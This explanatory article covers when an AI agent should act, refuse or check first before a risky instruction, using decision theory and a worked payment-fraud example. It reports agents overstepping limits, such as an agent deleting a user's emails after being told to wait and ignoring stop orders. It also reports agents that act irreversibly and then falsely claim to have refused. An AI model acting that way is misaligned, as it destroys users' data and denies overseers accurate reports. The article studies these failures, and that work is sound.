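# When an AI agent should check before carrying out a risky instruction

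## The choice between acting, refusing and checking first

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out tasks by using tools. It can read files, run commands, send messages and make payments, often for hours with nobody watching. Some instructions are costly to carry out or hard to undo. An agent given one can act on it, refuse it, or check first. Checking guards against a wrong instruction, but it takes time and often interrupts a person, so the agent needs a way to tell when checking is worthwhile.

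In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, asked an open-source agent called OpenClaw to suggest which of her emails it would archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to" (message reproduced in Willison, 2026). The agent started deleting anyway. She ordered it to stop three times in about two minutes from her phone, but it kept issuing commands, and she had to run to the computer that hosted it. Accounts of the damage differ. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, reported that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records an attempt to delete emails.

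The same routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Yue thought her real inbox was too big for the agent's context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. When the window fills up, the software replaces older text with a summary, a step called compaction, and she believed the summary had left out her instruction to wait. She was not certain this was the full explanation. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she had already removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files, but thought she might have missed one.

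An experiment modelled on her case supports most of her explanation. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran 100 sessions in which an agent had to suggest deletions and wait for approval. The agent deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards, a scripted message prompted it to continue but did not authorise any deletion, and it deleted emails in 30 sessions. The summary had kept the instruction to wait in only 25 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in just two of those. But when the researchers repeated the instruction right after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions, so the loss of the instruction cannot explain all the deletions.

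Standing instructions to ask first seem especially easy to lose during compaction, because they describe how to work rather than what to build. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that in records of real coding sessions, compaction dropped instructions about how to work, or what not to do, six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

### Four ways an instruction can be bad

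Yue typed a clear instruction, but the version the agent still had after compaction was faulty. It therefore helps to define a bad instruction as one that the person entitled to give it, knowing the facts, would not want carried out as the agent understands it. An instruction can be bad in this sense because it is ambiguous, its giver is mistaken, it rests on outdated facts, or it is forged.

Ambiguity is the most ordinary of these. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two cases adapted from the company's log of incidents with its own coding agents. In one, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a piece of software). The agent issued a command to delete branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. In the other, a user wrote "cancel my job", and the agent searched a computing cluster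 and tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else.

Someone giving an instruction may mean exactly what they say but be wrong about the facts. In one test case in *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026), a user has seen an email warning that their account is frozen and asks the agent to open the email and follow the steps to unfreeze it. The request is genuine and easy to understand, but the alert is false.

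Other instructions were right when they were given but are now out of date. The risk grows when agents keep notes for weeks and act on them later, a problem that *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) addresses. An instruction can also go out of date within a second. *Great Listeners, Poor Decision-Makers* (2026), which deals with agents that take spoken orders, gives the example of a speaker who says "Fifty, sorry, fifteen". An agent that acts as soon as it hears "fifty" will use the wrong number.

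A forged instruction is one that the apparent giver never gave. In business email compromise, for example, a fraudster takes over or imitates an email account to trigger a transfer of money. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) records 24,768 complaints of this fraud in 2025, with losses of $3.05 billion, or about $123,000 per complaint.

An agent can also misbehave while carrying out a good instruction, for instance by searching files for passwords nobody offered it, and checking the instruction would not catch that.

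### A payment to a new account

Suppose a company uses an agent to pay its bills. An email arrives in the finance manager's name, with an order to pay a regular supplier $40,000 and the details of a new bank account for the payment. All four faults are possible here. The manager may have meant a different invoice from the one the agent has matched to the order. The supplier may have changed banks again since the manager wrote. A criminal may have posed as the supplier and sent the manager false bank details. Nacha (2019), the body that sets the rules for direct bank transfers in the United States, calls this scheme vendor impersonation fraud. Finally, the manager may never have written the email.

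This example assumes a 5% chance that the instruction is bad. If the agent pays a bad instruction, the company loses the whole $40,000. If it refuses a good one, the company loses $800, say in late fees and staff time. The company loses nothing if the agent refuses a bad instruction or pays a good one, since it owed the money for the good one anyway. Using a single loss figure for all four faults is a simplification, because money sent to the wrong honest recipient is easier to recover than money sent to a thief.

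| | Instruction is good (95%) | Instruction is bad (5%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | $0 | $40,000 | $2,000 |
| Refuse | $800 | $0 | $760 |

The expected loss, meaning the average over many such emails, is $2,000 for paying (5% of $40,000) and $760 for refusing (95% of $800). If these were the only two options, the agent should refuse, even though the instruction is 95% likely to be good.

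The point at which the answer changes is easy to find. Write p for the chance that the instruction is bad, L for the stakes (the loss if the agent carries out a bad instruction) and K for the cost of refusing a good one. Acting has an expected loss of pL and refusing an expected loss of (1 − p)K. The two are equal when

pL = (1 − p)K, which gives p = K / (K + L).

This is the break-even probability, which in the example is 800 / 40,800, or about 2%. Paying is better than refusing only when the probability is below that, which means the agent has to be about 98% sure of the instruction. Here the probability is 5%, well above the threshold, so refusing is better than paying.

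The break-even probability depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so multiplying both by ten doesn't change it. Changing just one of them can reverse the decision. If the chance of a bad instruction is still 5% and a wrongful refusal still costs $800, the agent should pay any bill below $15,200. If the bill is the full $40,000, paying becomes the better choice once a wrongful refusal costs more than about $2,105, as it might if the supplier would halt a delivery. The ratio was extreme for Yue's inbox, because waiting for her approval would have taken a little time, while a wrong deletion could have lost emails she needed. Even a very small chance of error was therefore enough to rule out deleting.

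The formula is much older than AI agents. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, treated the general problem for classifiers, programs that sort cases into classes, when some errors cost more than others. He warned against tables of costs that make no economic sense. It would be such a mistake to enter $40,000 as the cost of paying a valid invoice for that amount, because the payment also settles a debt. *Great Listeners, Poor Decision-Makers* adapts a related rule, in which a classifier declines to answer when its confidence falls below a level set by the costs. In that paper, the agent compares acting with asking, and the confidence it needs before acting likewise rises with the cost of being wrong.

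One objection to using expected loss is that it treats a one-in-a-thousand chance of ruin as equal to the certain loss of a thousandth of the company, and few owners would. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* addresses this by adding a second test. The agent may proceed only if the expected loss is low enough and the probability of a loss above a chosen size is below a fixed limit. For a company that can survive losing $40,000, the expected-loss test is enough.

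### Why "always ask" and "never ask" both fail

So far the payments agent has had only two options, and the better one still turns away 19 good payments for every bad one it stops. The third option is a check, which is any step the agent takes before acting in order to learn whether it should carry out the instruction. Checks come in several kinds:

- A lookup reads records or the state of a system and interrupts nobody. The payments agent could see whether the supplier's file already lists the new account.
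- A clarifying question asks what the instruction means, for example which of two open invoices the manager wants paid.
- A confirmation describes an intended action and asks a person to approve it: "I am about to send $40,000 to this new account. Shall I go ahead?"
- An identity challenge tests whether the instruction comes from the person it claims to come from. The FBI's *Business Email Compromise* (2024) recommends one for just this situation, advising businesses to verify changes of account details through a second channel. A reply to the email would not do, since it might go straight to the forger.

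The simplest policy is never to check first. Out of a thousand emails like the one in the example, 50 would be bad. An agent that made every payment would lose the company $2 million. One that refused every payment would lose it $760,000 and would be useless for paying suppliers who change banks, but a safety test that counted only harmful actions would give it a perfect score. *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by testing 20 models on pairs of near-identical scenarios, one in which the agent could safely do what the user wanted and one in which it could not. It also records separately whether a model acted, asked for missing information, asked for confirmation, gathered data, proposed an alternative or refused.

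Their results give little reason to let agents rely on their own judgement about when to go ahead. When a request could be fulfilled safely, the leading models acted unsafely in 5–7% of cases. When it could not, and the agent should have intervened in some way, the leading models acted unsafely in 27–40% of cases, and general open-weight models (those whose developers publish the trained parameters) did so in 58–83%.

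The opposite policy is to ask a person to confirm everything. For a long time Claude Code came close to this by default, requesting approval before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests. That figure proves little by itself, since most of the commands were probably harmless and a careful reviewer would have approved them too. Anthropic got stronger evidence from a controlled experiment, in which it had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session and replaced one approval request with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The testers had none of their own code at risk, so developers on real projects may look harder, and Anthropic published the figure in support of an automated replacement for these prompts. Even so, developers would have to be much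 more careful than the testers were for confirmation to be a dependable safeguard.

In the payment example, suppose the agent asked the finance manager to confirm all thousand payments, and the manager caught bad ones at the testers' rate. About 43 of the 50 bad payments would go through, losing about $1.7 million. That is more than twice the cost of refusing everything, before counting the manager's time. A manager who got one such request a month would surely do better, because people take less care over approvals as requests pile up, a decline known as approval fatigue.

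People also find ways around a rule that interrupts them constantly, so an agent meant to always ask can end up hardly ever asking. In Anthropic's data, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point switched to the mode that skips approval prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed commands that control a computer directly. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off.

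A workable rule therefore has the agent check in some cases and not in others. Pauker and Kassirer (1980) derived a rule of this form for medicine in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*. They considered a doctor who can withhold treatment, order a test or treat at once, and set two thresholds for the probability of disease. The doctor withholds treatment below the lower threshold, treats without testing above the higher one, and orders the test only between the two. *CATWAY* (2026) applies the same idea to a robot that can execute an instruction, ask about it or refuse it, and derives the thresholds from a table of penalties.

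The payments agent would then pay without checking when the chance of a bad instruction is far below 2%, refuse outright when it is very high, and check somewhere in between. Whether 5% falls in that middle range depends on the cost of the check and on its value of information, which is how much learning the answer would lower the expected loss.

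## Estimating the stakes and the chance that the instruction is wrong

The payment example came with its numbers filled in, but a working agent has to estimate them. How accurate it needs to be depends on how close it is to the break-even probability of about 2%. Here are the expected losses for the $40,000 payment at three probabilities, with a wrongful refusal still costing $800:

| Chance that the instruction is bad | Pay | Refuse | Better choice |
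|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $2,000 | $760 | Refuse |
| 2% | $800 | $784 | Refuse, by $16 |
| 1% | $400 | $792 | Pay |

An agent that puts the chance at 1% when it is really 5% will pay, and lose an average of $1,240 more per email than if it had refused. An agent that makes the opposite mistake, refusing when the chance is really 1%, loses about a third as much, an average of $392 more per email than if it had paid.

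Errors in estimating the stakes matter in the same way. With a 5% chance that the instruction is wrong, the agent would wrongly pay only if it estimated the loss at less than the $15,200 worked out earlier, which is well under half the true figure, so a rough estimate is often enough.

### What a mistake would cost

The stakes depend heavily on whether anyone can undo the action. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for undoing an action exactly. A full record of the earlier state must exist, whoever undoes the action must be able to restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the change. A payment to a stranger's account fails the second and third conditions, because getting the money back depends on a bank and the stranger has already received it.

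An action can also become harder to undo as time passes. When Waghmare and Sufi restored a file from a saved copy, they wiped out work that a second writer had added after the agent's edit. Merging the versions kept the second writer's work if the two edits were in separate paragraphs, but not if they overlapped.

Reversibility is hard to judge. Waghmare and Sufi drafted ratings for 536 tools on a five-level scale, from tools that only read data to those with irreversible effects, such as sending content to outsiders. One of them then re-rated 148 of the tools with an AI's help and agreed with the draft on only 75. Most of the differing ratings were more severe than the draft. Some disagreements were about whether outsiders would see a change and who could reverse it.

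Shang and colleagues varied six aspects of risk in their test scenarios: whether the action can be reversed, how harmful its direct output is, how many people or things it affects, how vulnerable they are, how much else depends on them, and whether anyone can stop the action before it takes effect. When the researchers removed the chance to stop the action, models acted unsafely in 52.3% of the cases they had previously handled safely. The same action is riskier when nobody reviews it, so these cases called for more caution than the models showed.

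An action can also put later decisions at risk. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) grades severity partly by whether an action gives someone lasting access. If the payments agent saves the new account in the supplier's file, later payments will go there too, so more than $40,000 is at stake.

The chance of recovery lowers the stakes. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) multiplies the chance that someone detects the harm by the chance of repairing it once detected. If the company would notice 60% of bad payments in time, and could get all the money back in half of those cases, it would recover 30% on average and the stakes would fall to $28,000. But a capable attacker hides the traces and moves quickly, which lowers both chances, so the example keeps the full $40,000.

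Who bears the loss also matters. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (Bhatia and Neuman, 2026) describes an agent that pays a holding deposit on a flat for a tenant. The letting agency's own agent then demands the tenant's complete bank history and biometric identification, and a security monitor halts the process. This protects the tenant's data, but the tenant loses the deposit without getting to choose between the two. Similarly, the $800 in the payment example counts only what a wrongful refusal costs the company. If a small supplier couldn't pay its staff that week, the table would not include that loss.

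Some losses are too large or too uncertain to average sensibly. Suppose there is one chance in a hundred that a bad payment leads to a $10 million loss, perhaps because the thief learns how to get into the payment system. The average stakes rise to $139,600 and the break-even probability falls to about 0.6%. If the chance is one in a thousand, the break-even probability is about 1.6%. Few companies have the data to tell these two cases apart. A fixed limit on what the agent may pay based on an email is easier to defend, because the company only has to know how much it can afford to lose. The extra test in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* sets a related limit. In the paper's main experiment, the test allowed at most a 5% chance of a loss above the chosen size, which would be far too high if that loss meant bankruptcy.

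### The extra cost of an irreversible choice

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and independently Claude Henry, showed that an irreversible choice has an extra disadvantage when the person choosing will learn more later. Arrow and Fisher studied development that destroys a natural environment. Someone who compares only the average outcomes expected today will go ahead too often, because they ignore the value of still being able to choose later.

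Suppose the instruction in the payment example has only a 1% chance of being bad, so paying is better than refusing. Suppose also that waiting a day costs $100, and that a statement from the supplier may arrive overnight and show whether the new account is genuine.

| | Pay today | Wait a day, then decide |
|---|---|---|
| No statement comes | $400 | $500 |
| The statement comes | $400 | $100 |

Waiting costs the agent $100. If no statement comes, the agent faces the same decision as before and pays, for a total expected loss of $500. If the statement comes, the agent pays only if the account is genuine, so its total loss is $100. Paying today has an expected loss of $400. If the agent knows the statement is coming, paying today is therefore $300 worse than waiting, but an agent that ignores the statement would calculate that paying today is $100 better.

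If the bank could reverse the payment in full at no charge, the agent should pay today, read the statement tomorrow and take the money back if necessary. The extra cost arises only because the payment is final. The example also assumes the statement comes whether or not the agent pays. If the agent could get the statement only by paying, it would gain nothing by waiting.

### Asking the model how confident it is

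The easiest way to estimate the probability that an instruction is wrong is to ask the model. Most of the evidence on this method concerns how well agents predict whether they will complete a task, rather than whether the instruction is wrong. An agent may correctly predict that it can complete a $40,000 transfer even if the recipient is a criminal. Still, the results give little reason to trust the probabilities that models produce.

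In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models a series of nine coding jobs that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. Each job had a 50% chance of being within the model's ability. Every model overestimated its chances, even after seeing its own failures. But the models' decisions to accept or decline were roughly rational given the probabilities they stated. Teaching an agent the break-even formula would therefore not be enough, because the agent would apply it to an overestimate of its chance of success.

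The errors can be very large. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had three models judge proposed solutions to 100 software tasks:

| Model | Average predicted success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

All three models now have newer versions, so the gaps may have changed. But the gaps were between 34 and 55 percentage points, and a shift of about three points is enough to change the payment decision.

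Telling the models to look for bugs reduced the overconfidence. The average gap between stated confidence and actual success, known as the expected calibration error, fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude Opus 4.5. For GPT-5.2-Codex, a standard statistical correction of the original answers cut the error much further, to 0.01. But good calibration is not enough, because a model that gave every task a 35% chance of success would be perfectly calibrated if 35% of them succeeded, yet its estimates would be useless for picking out the failures. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found roughly the reverse problem in agents' stated confidence, which helped to rank cases but could not serve as a probability without correction.

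The reliability of a confidence score also depends on when it is taken. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on long research tasks and measured how often a successful attempt had a higher confidence score than a failed one, where 50% is no better than guessing. At the end of a task the figure was 85%. Halfway through, none of the signals tested did better than 60%, apparently because agents often abandon one line of search for another. That is a problem if the irreversible step comes in the middle of a task. The agent's verdict afterwards comes too late to prevent the action, and it may also be false. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes agents that carry out an irreversible action and then claim to have refused.

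Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that a designer cannot simply combine an agent's confidence in its separate steps to estimate its overall chance of success. Ten steps that are each 95% reliable give about a 60% chance of overall success if the errors are independent, but a 95% chance if the errors all occur in the same attempts. In experiments with four models, they also found that stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than the step number alone.

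Training can improve a model's estimates of its own chance of success. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, gave a small model a reward of 1 − (c − Y)², where c is its stated confidence and Y is 1 if the attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails. On average, this reward is highest when c equals the true probability of success. In a simulated household, the model's calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. The model had mostly learned which tasks it would fail, and it remained much weaker at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. A payments agent with the same limitation might learn that changes of bank account are risky without learning which are fraudulent.

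### Fitting a model to past cases

Another method is to fit a statistical model to earlier cases, with the agent's stated confidence as one input. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* does this for facts in an agent's notes. Its model also uses the age and source of each fact, and how many other records support or contradict it. On test cases, the calibration error was 0.319 for the raw confidence and 0.082 for the fitted probabilities. The system let harmful actions through in 66% of cases when it relied on raw confidence. When it used the fitted probabilities to decide which facts to re-check, it let none through and still allowed every safe action. These test cases were simulated tasks of the same kinds as the training cases. In another simulated environment, the method let harmful actions through in about 8% of cases.

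For the payments agent, useful features might include how often the supplier has changed banks and whether the manager usually sends such orders by email. But fraud is rare. A company that has received 100 such emails, none of them bad, cannot rule out a 3% rate of bad emails with 95% confidence, and it would need about 150 clean emails to rule out the break-even rate. Some faults leave no reliable record. Bhatia and Neuman argue that nobody can observe what a user meant, so later feedback shows only what the user was willing to accept.

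Even a well-fitted model goes out of date. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that the link between predicted confidence and actual outcomes changes when the underlying rates change. Suppose 5% of these emails were bad when the company fitted its model, and the model gives one reassuring email a 1% chance of being bad. If the share of bad emails rises to 10%, and good and bad emails otherwise look the same as before, the chance that this email is bad becomes about 2.1%, and an agent still using the 1% figure would go on paying when it should refuse.

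### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a set of plausible answers instead of a probability, with a guarantee of how often the set will contain the right one. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, applied it to robots that take spoken or written instructions. In one of their examples, a person asks a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a metal bowl and a plastic one on the counter. With a target of 85%, the method works like this:

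1. The researchers collect 400 example situations and label each with the action the person wanted.
2. For each situation, a language model writes four possible actions, and the software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model's probability for each option serves as its confidence.
3. For each example, the researchers subtract the model's confidence in the correct option from 1. A high score means that the model thought the correct option unlikely.
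4. They sort the scores from low to high and take the one at position 0.85 × 401, rounded up, which is the 341st. Call this score q.
5. In a new situation, the robot keeps every option in which the model's confidence is at least 1 − q. If exactly one is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks the person.

Suppose q is 0.9, so an option needs a confidence of at least 10%. If the model assigns 60% to the plastic bowl and 30% to the metal bowl, both qualify and the robot asks which one the person means.

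The guarantee comes from a counting argument. If the new situation comes from the same source as the 400 examples, its score is equally likely to fall at any of the 401 positions in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 341/401 chance, or just over 85%, of falling within the first 341, and in those cases the correct option is in the set. Ren and colleagues used a slightly stricter cutoff, to be 99% sure that the guarantee held for the examples they had collected.

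This works even if the model's confidence is badly calibrated, but the robot then has to ask more often. In a kitchen test with an 85% target, the robot chose a correct plan in 87% of trials and asked for help in 67%. A simpler method, which added up the model's uncalibrated confidence scores, needed help in 81% of trials to reach the same success rate. With GPT-3.5, which was biased towards certain answer letters, the calibrated method still met its target, but the robot asked for help in 86% of cases. A later method, *LBAP* (2024), adds an estimate of whether each action is feasible.

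For risky instructions, the main weakness is that the guarantee holds only on average. In the payment example, 95% of the instructions are good, so an agent that always kept "pay" as its only option would meet a 95% coverage target without ever asking a question, even though it would pay every fraudulent request. Setting a separate cutoff for bad instructions would fix this, but the company would need enough labelled bad examples. A forged email can also be clear enough to leave only one reading, in which case the agent goes ahead without asking.

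The guarantee also depends on new requests resembling the old ones. If the company starts buying from a different kind of supplier, a new email is no longer equally likely to fall at any position in the ranking, and the true coverage could be well below the target. A robot can cause such a change itself, since each action affects the situations it meets next. Ren and colleagues dealt with this by calibrating on whole sequences of steps, scoring each sequence by the step at which the model was least confident in the correct action. That does not help against someone who chooses the requests deliberately, such as a fraudster who looks for a wording that the model misreads with high confidence and sends it repeatedly. Coverage on those emails could be zero, even though the cutoff was correct for the calibration examples.

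## Working out whether a question is worth its cost

In the payment example, paying has an expected loss of $2,000 and refusing an expected loss of $760. Suppose the agent can also spend $10 to call a number already on file and ask whether the new account is right. Assume the call confirms 98% of good instructions and 5% of bad ones, since the person who answers may be careless, or the fraudster may have fooled them too. The agent should call if the answer would lower its expected loss by more than $10.

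### The value of an answer

Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961), in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, worked out how to calculate this for statisticians deciding whether to collect a sample. The agent considers each answer it might get, finds the best decision after that answer, and averages the expected losses of those decisions. It then subtracts this average from the expected loss of the best decision it could make now:

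value of information = min E[loss(a)] − Σ P(y) × min E[loss(a) | y]

Here a is an action (pay or refuse), and "min" means the agent picks the action with the lowest expected loss. P(y) is the probability of getting answer y, and E[loss(a) | y] is the expected loss of action a once the agent knows that answer. The formula leaves out the cost of asking, which Raiffa and Schlaifer subtract afterwards to get what they call the expected net gain of sampling.

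The payment example is easiest to follow with 10,000 emails, of which 9,500 are good and 500 are bad:

| Answer to the call | Good | Bad | Share that are bad | Total loss if the agent pays | Total loss if it refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 9,310 | 25 | 0.27% | $1,000,000 | $7,448,000 |
| Not confirmed | 190 | 475 | 71% | $19,000,000 | $152,000 |

The agent should pay after a confirmation and refuse otherwise. The total loss is then $1,152,000, or $115.20 per email. Without the call, the lowest loss it could achieve was $760 per email, so the call saves $644.80 per email, or $634.80 after its cost.

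An infallible check would reduce the expected loss to zero, so it would be worth $760. No check on this payment can be worth more, so the agent can rule out any check that costs over $760 without working out how reliable it is. Howard (1966), in *Information Value Theory*, called this ideal check "clairvoyance" and also used its value as an upper limit. After the phone call, all further checks together can save at most $115.20 per email on average.

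### Only an answer that can change the decision has value

The value of information is never negative. Let a* be the best action now. The agent could ignore the answer and take a* anyway, and its expected loss would be the same as before, because the expected loss of a* averaged over the possible answers equals its original expected loss. If another action is better after one of the answers, the agent can switch to it and lower its expected loss. If a* is still the best action after every possible answer, the value is zero.

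The lecture slides *Sequential Decisions* add that waiting for free evidence is strictly better than deciding now if the evidence might change the decision.

In the payment example, the agent would refuse to pay the $40,000 bill if it couldn't call. Refusing would already stop a bad payment, so all of the call's value comes from the 93% of cases in which the agent gets a confirmation and pays. With a $5,000 bill, the agent would pay even if it couldn't call, so the call's value comes from stopping bad payments.

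A designer can easily get this wrong by scoring a check by how much it reduces the risk of the agent's proposed action. Suppose the agent proposes to pay. Paying all 10,000 bills loses $1 million on the confirmed ones and $19 million on the others, an average of $2,000 per bill, which is the same as the expected loss before the call. A confirmation lowers the estimated risk of paying and a failure to confirm raises it, but these changes cancel out on average. Since the call costs $10, its score is −$10.

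*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* proves that this happens with every check, provided that the check changes nothing in the world and the agent updates its probabilities correctly. An agent that checked only when this score was positive would therefore never check anything. In practice, a check can change the world. If the call also alerted the manager to a break-in at their email account, the formula would leave out that benefit.

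### Small, medium and very large payments

If the amount L varies and the other numbers stay the same, the expected loss is 0.05L for paying without a call and $760 for refusing. If the agent calls and pays only after a confirmation, the expected loss is the sum of 0.0025L for bad payments wrongly confirmed, $15.20 for good payments not confirmed, and $10 for the call.

Calling is better than paying at once when 0.0025L + 25.20 is less than 0.05L, which is true for payments above about $531. Calling is better than refusing when 0.0025L + 25.20 is less than 760, which is true for payments below about $294,000.

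| Payment | Best choice without a call | Value of the call before its cost | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 | Pay | $0 | Pay |
| $1,000 | Pay | $32.30 | Call |
| $15,200 | Pay or refuse | $706.80 | Call |
| $40,000 | Refuse | $644.80 | Call |
| $250,000 | Refuse | $119.80 | Call |
| $300,000 | Refuse | $0 | Refuse, unless it has a better check |

The call is worth most for a $15,200 bill, where paying and refusing are equally good before the agent calls. Its value falls as the bill gets smaller or larger, and reaches zero once the answer can't change what the agent should do. For a $300 bill, the agent should pay even if nobody confirms the account, because a wrongful refusal would cost $800. For a $300,000 bill, it should refuse even after a confirmation, because a confirmed instruction still has a 0.27% chance of being bad. That makes the expected loss from paying about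 $803, slightly more than from refusing.

If the call confirmed 2.5% of bad instructions instead of 5%, the upper limit would double to about $588,000.

Both limits also depend on a wrongful refusal costing $800 whatever the size of the bill, which is doubtful for a $300 invoice. If a wrongful refusal always cost 2% of the bill, as it does at $40,000, the call would be worth about 1.6% of the bill. The agent should then call to check every payment above roughly $620, with no upper limit.

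### A general theorem with the same three ranges

*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* proves a general version of this result for an agent that relies on one uncertain fact and has one check available, which is equally reliable whether the fact is true or false. As the loss from a wrong action grows and everything else stays the same, the best choice changes from acting, to checking, to refusing without a check. If the check costs too much, the best choice changes directly from acting to refusing. If the check is infallible and its cost is low enough, checking remains the best choice however large the loss becomes.

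An agent needs to be able to refuse without asking first when the stakes are so high that no answer would justify going ahead. If it always asked more questions as the stakes rose, it would waste people's time in these cases.

The theorem treats refusals differently from the payment example. It charges the agent for every refusal, including the refusal of a bad instruction. With K for that charge, refusing is the best choice without a check when pL is greater than K, and the check is then worthwhile if

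cost of the check < π(K − Lp⁺)

where π is the chance of a confirmation and p⁺ is the chance that the instruction is bad despite one. In the payment example, the right-hand side comes to $646.80, only $2 more than before. The upper limit hardly moves either, at about $295,000. But the lower limit rises from $531 to about $1,331, because most of the payments that the call stops are bad ones, and the company now pays $800 for stopping each of them.

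Whether refusing a bad instruction should count as a loss depends on what happens after the refusal. A company loses nothing by ignoring a forged invoice. But if the manager sent a real order with one wrong digit in the account number, somebody still has to sort it out and the supplier has to wait, so it makes sense to count that refusal as a loss.

The same paper tests AMV-Guard, a program built on these ideas. Whenever an agent proposes an action that would change something, the program identifies the remembered facts the action relies on and estimates how likely each one is to be wrong. It then calculates the value of every available check, runs the one whose value most exceeds its cost, and updates its estimates. It repeats this until no check is worth its cost, then allows or declines the action.

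The researchers tried this in ToolSandbox, a simulated environment in which agents send messages and change phone settings:

| Method | Harmful actions let through | Average cost of checks |
|---|---|---|
| Never check | 66.7% | 0 |
| Check everything possible | 23.7% | 1.98 |
| Choose the checks in advance | 0% | 1.84 |
| AMV-Guard | 0% | 1.22 |

The agent that checked everything still did a lot of harm, because it did not weigh the remaining risk against the possible loss before going ahead. The third method used the same probabilities as AMV-Guard but did not reconsider its choice of checks after each answer. AMV-Guard matched its safety record at 34% lower cost, and both allowed every safe action. These figures exclude cases in which the agent misunderstood its task from the start. With those included, about 7% of AMV-Guard's runs ended in harm.

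AMV-Guard also looks for pairs of checks that are worth running together even though neither is worth running alone. In development tests, it allowed 100% of safe actions with this feature and 17% without it.

In some other tests, AMV-Guard reduced the cost of checking but also completed fewer tasks. With another model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, it cut the cost by 59% compared with choosing the checks in advance, but the share of tasks completed fell from 74.8% to 70.2%. In AppWorld, a second simulated environment where the researchers could use only part of the method, it cut the cost by 21% and completed 28% of tasks, compared with 30.5% for choosing in advance and 35.5% for never checking.

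### Letting a language model do the calculation

AMV-Guard relies on a statistical model fitted to past cases. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, had the language model produce all the probabilities itself, with no extra training. Their method has five steps:

1. The model lists what the user might want and gives each possibility a probability.
2. It writes a few questions that have a fixed set of answers, such as yes or no.
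3. For each question, it predicts how the user would answer under each possibility, which gives the probability of each answer.
4. It imagines receiving each answer, revises the probabilities from step 1, and finds the best action and its expected score.
5. The software averages those scores, then subtracts the expected score of acting now and the cost of asking. If the best question has a positive result, the agent asks it and starts again. Otherwise it acts.

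Dong and colleagues tested this method with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both models from 2025, on four tasks. In the first, the agent used yes-or-no questions to guess which of 100 animals the user had in mind, for a reward of 1 point. In the second, it diagnosed one of 15 diseases from real conversations between doctors and patients, for a reward of 10 points. In the third, it chose a flight for a user whose earlier choices it had seen, and in the fourth, it shopped online from requests with some details removed. They compared the method with never asking, asking a fixed number of questions, letting the model decide when to ask, and asking until the model's stated confidence passed a threshold.

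By the paper's count, the method matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. With GPT-4.1 and a penalty of 0.05 points per question, it scored 9.07 on a combination of the animal and medical tasks, compared with 8.30 for the best fixed number of questions and 7.84 for the best confidence threshold. With a penalty of only 0.01 points, it scored 14.14, slightly less than the 14.40 for an agent that asked up to 20 questions every time. It did a little better than the alternatives at choosing flights and about as well at shopping.

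With Gemini, the researchers varied the cost of a question on the same combination of tasks and tried nine settings for the alternatives:

| Cost per question | Value-of-information method | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 (never ask) |

The exact margins are uncertain because another table in the paper gives lower Gemini scores at costs of 0.01 and 0.05, though the method leads there too. Some of its advantage probably comes from asking better questions, since it picks the most valuable of several candidates. In the medical task, Gemini got 55% of diagnoses right with this method after an average of 7.6 questions, but only 30% when it asked a fixed ten.

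In the last row of the table, the agent that could ask questions did worse than the one that never asked. An agent with accurate probabilities cannot do worse on average, because it asks only when it expects to gain more than the question costs. Unless this was bad luck, Gemini must have overestimated what it would learn from its questions. The mistake did little damage when questions cost less, but at 0.20 points each, the questions cost more than the answers were worth.

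### Why confidence and uncertainty are poor substitutes

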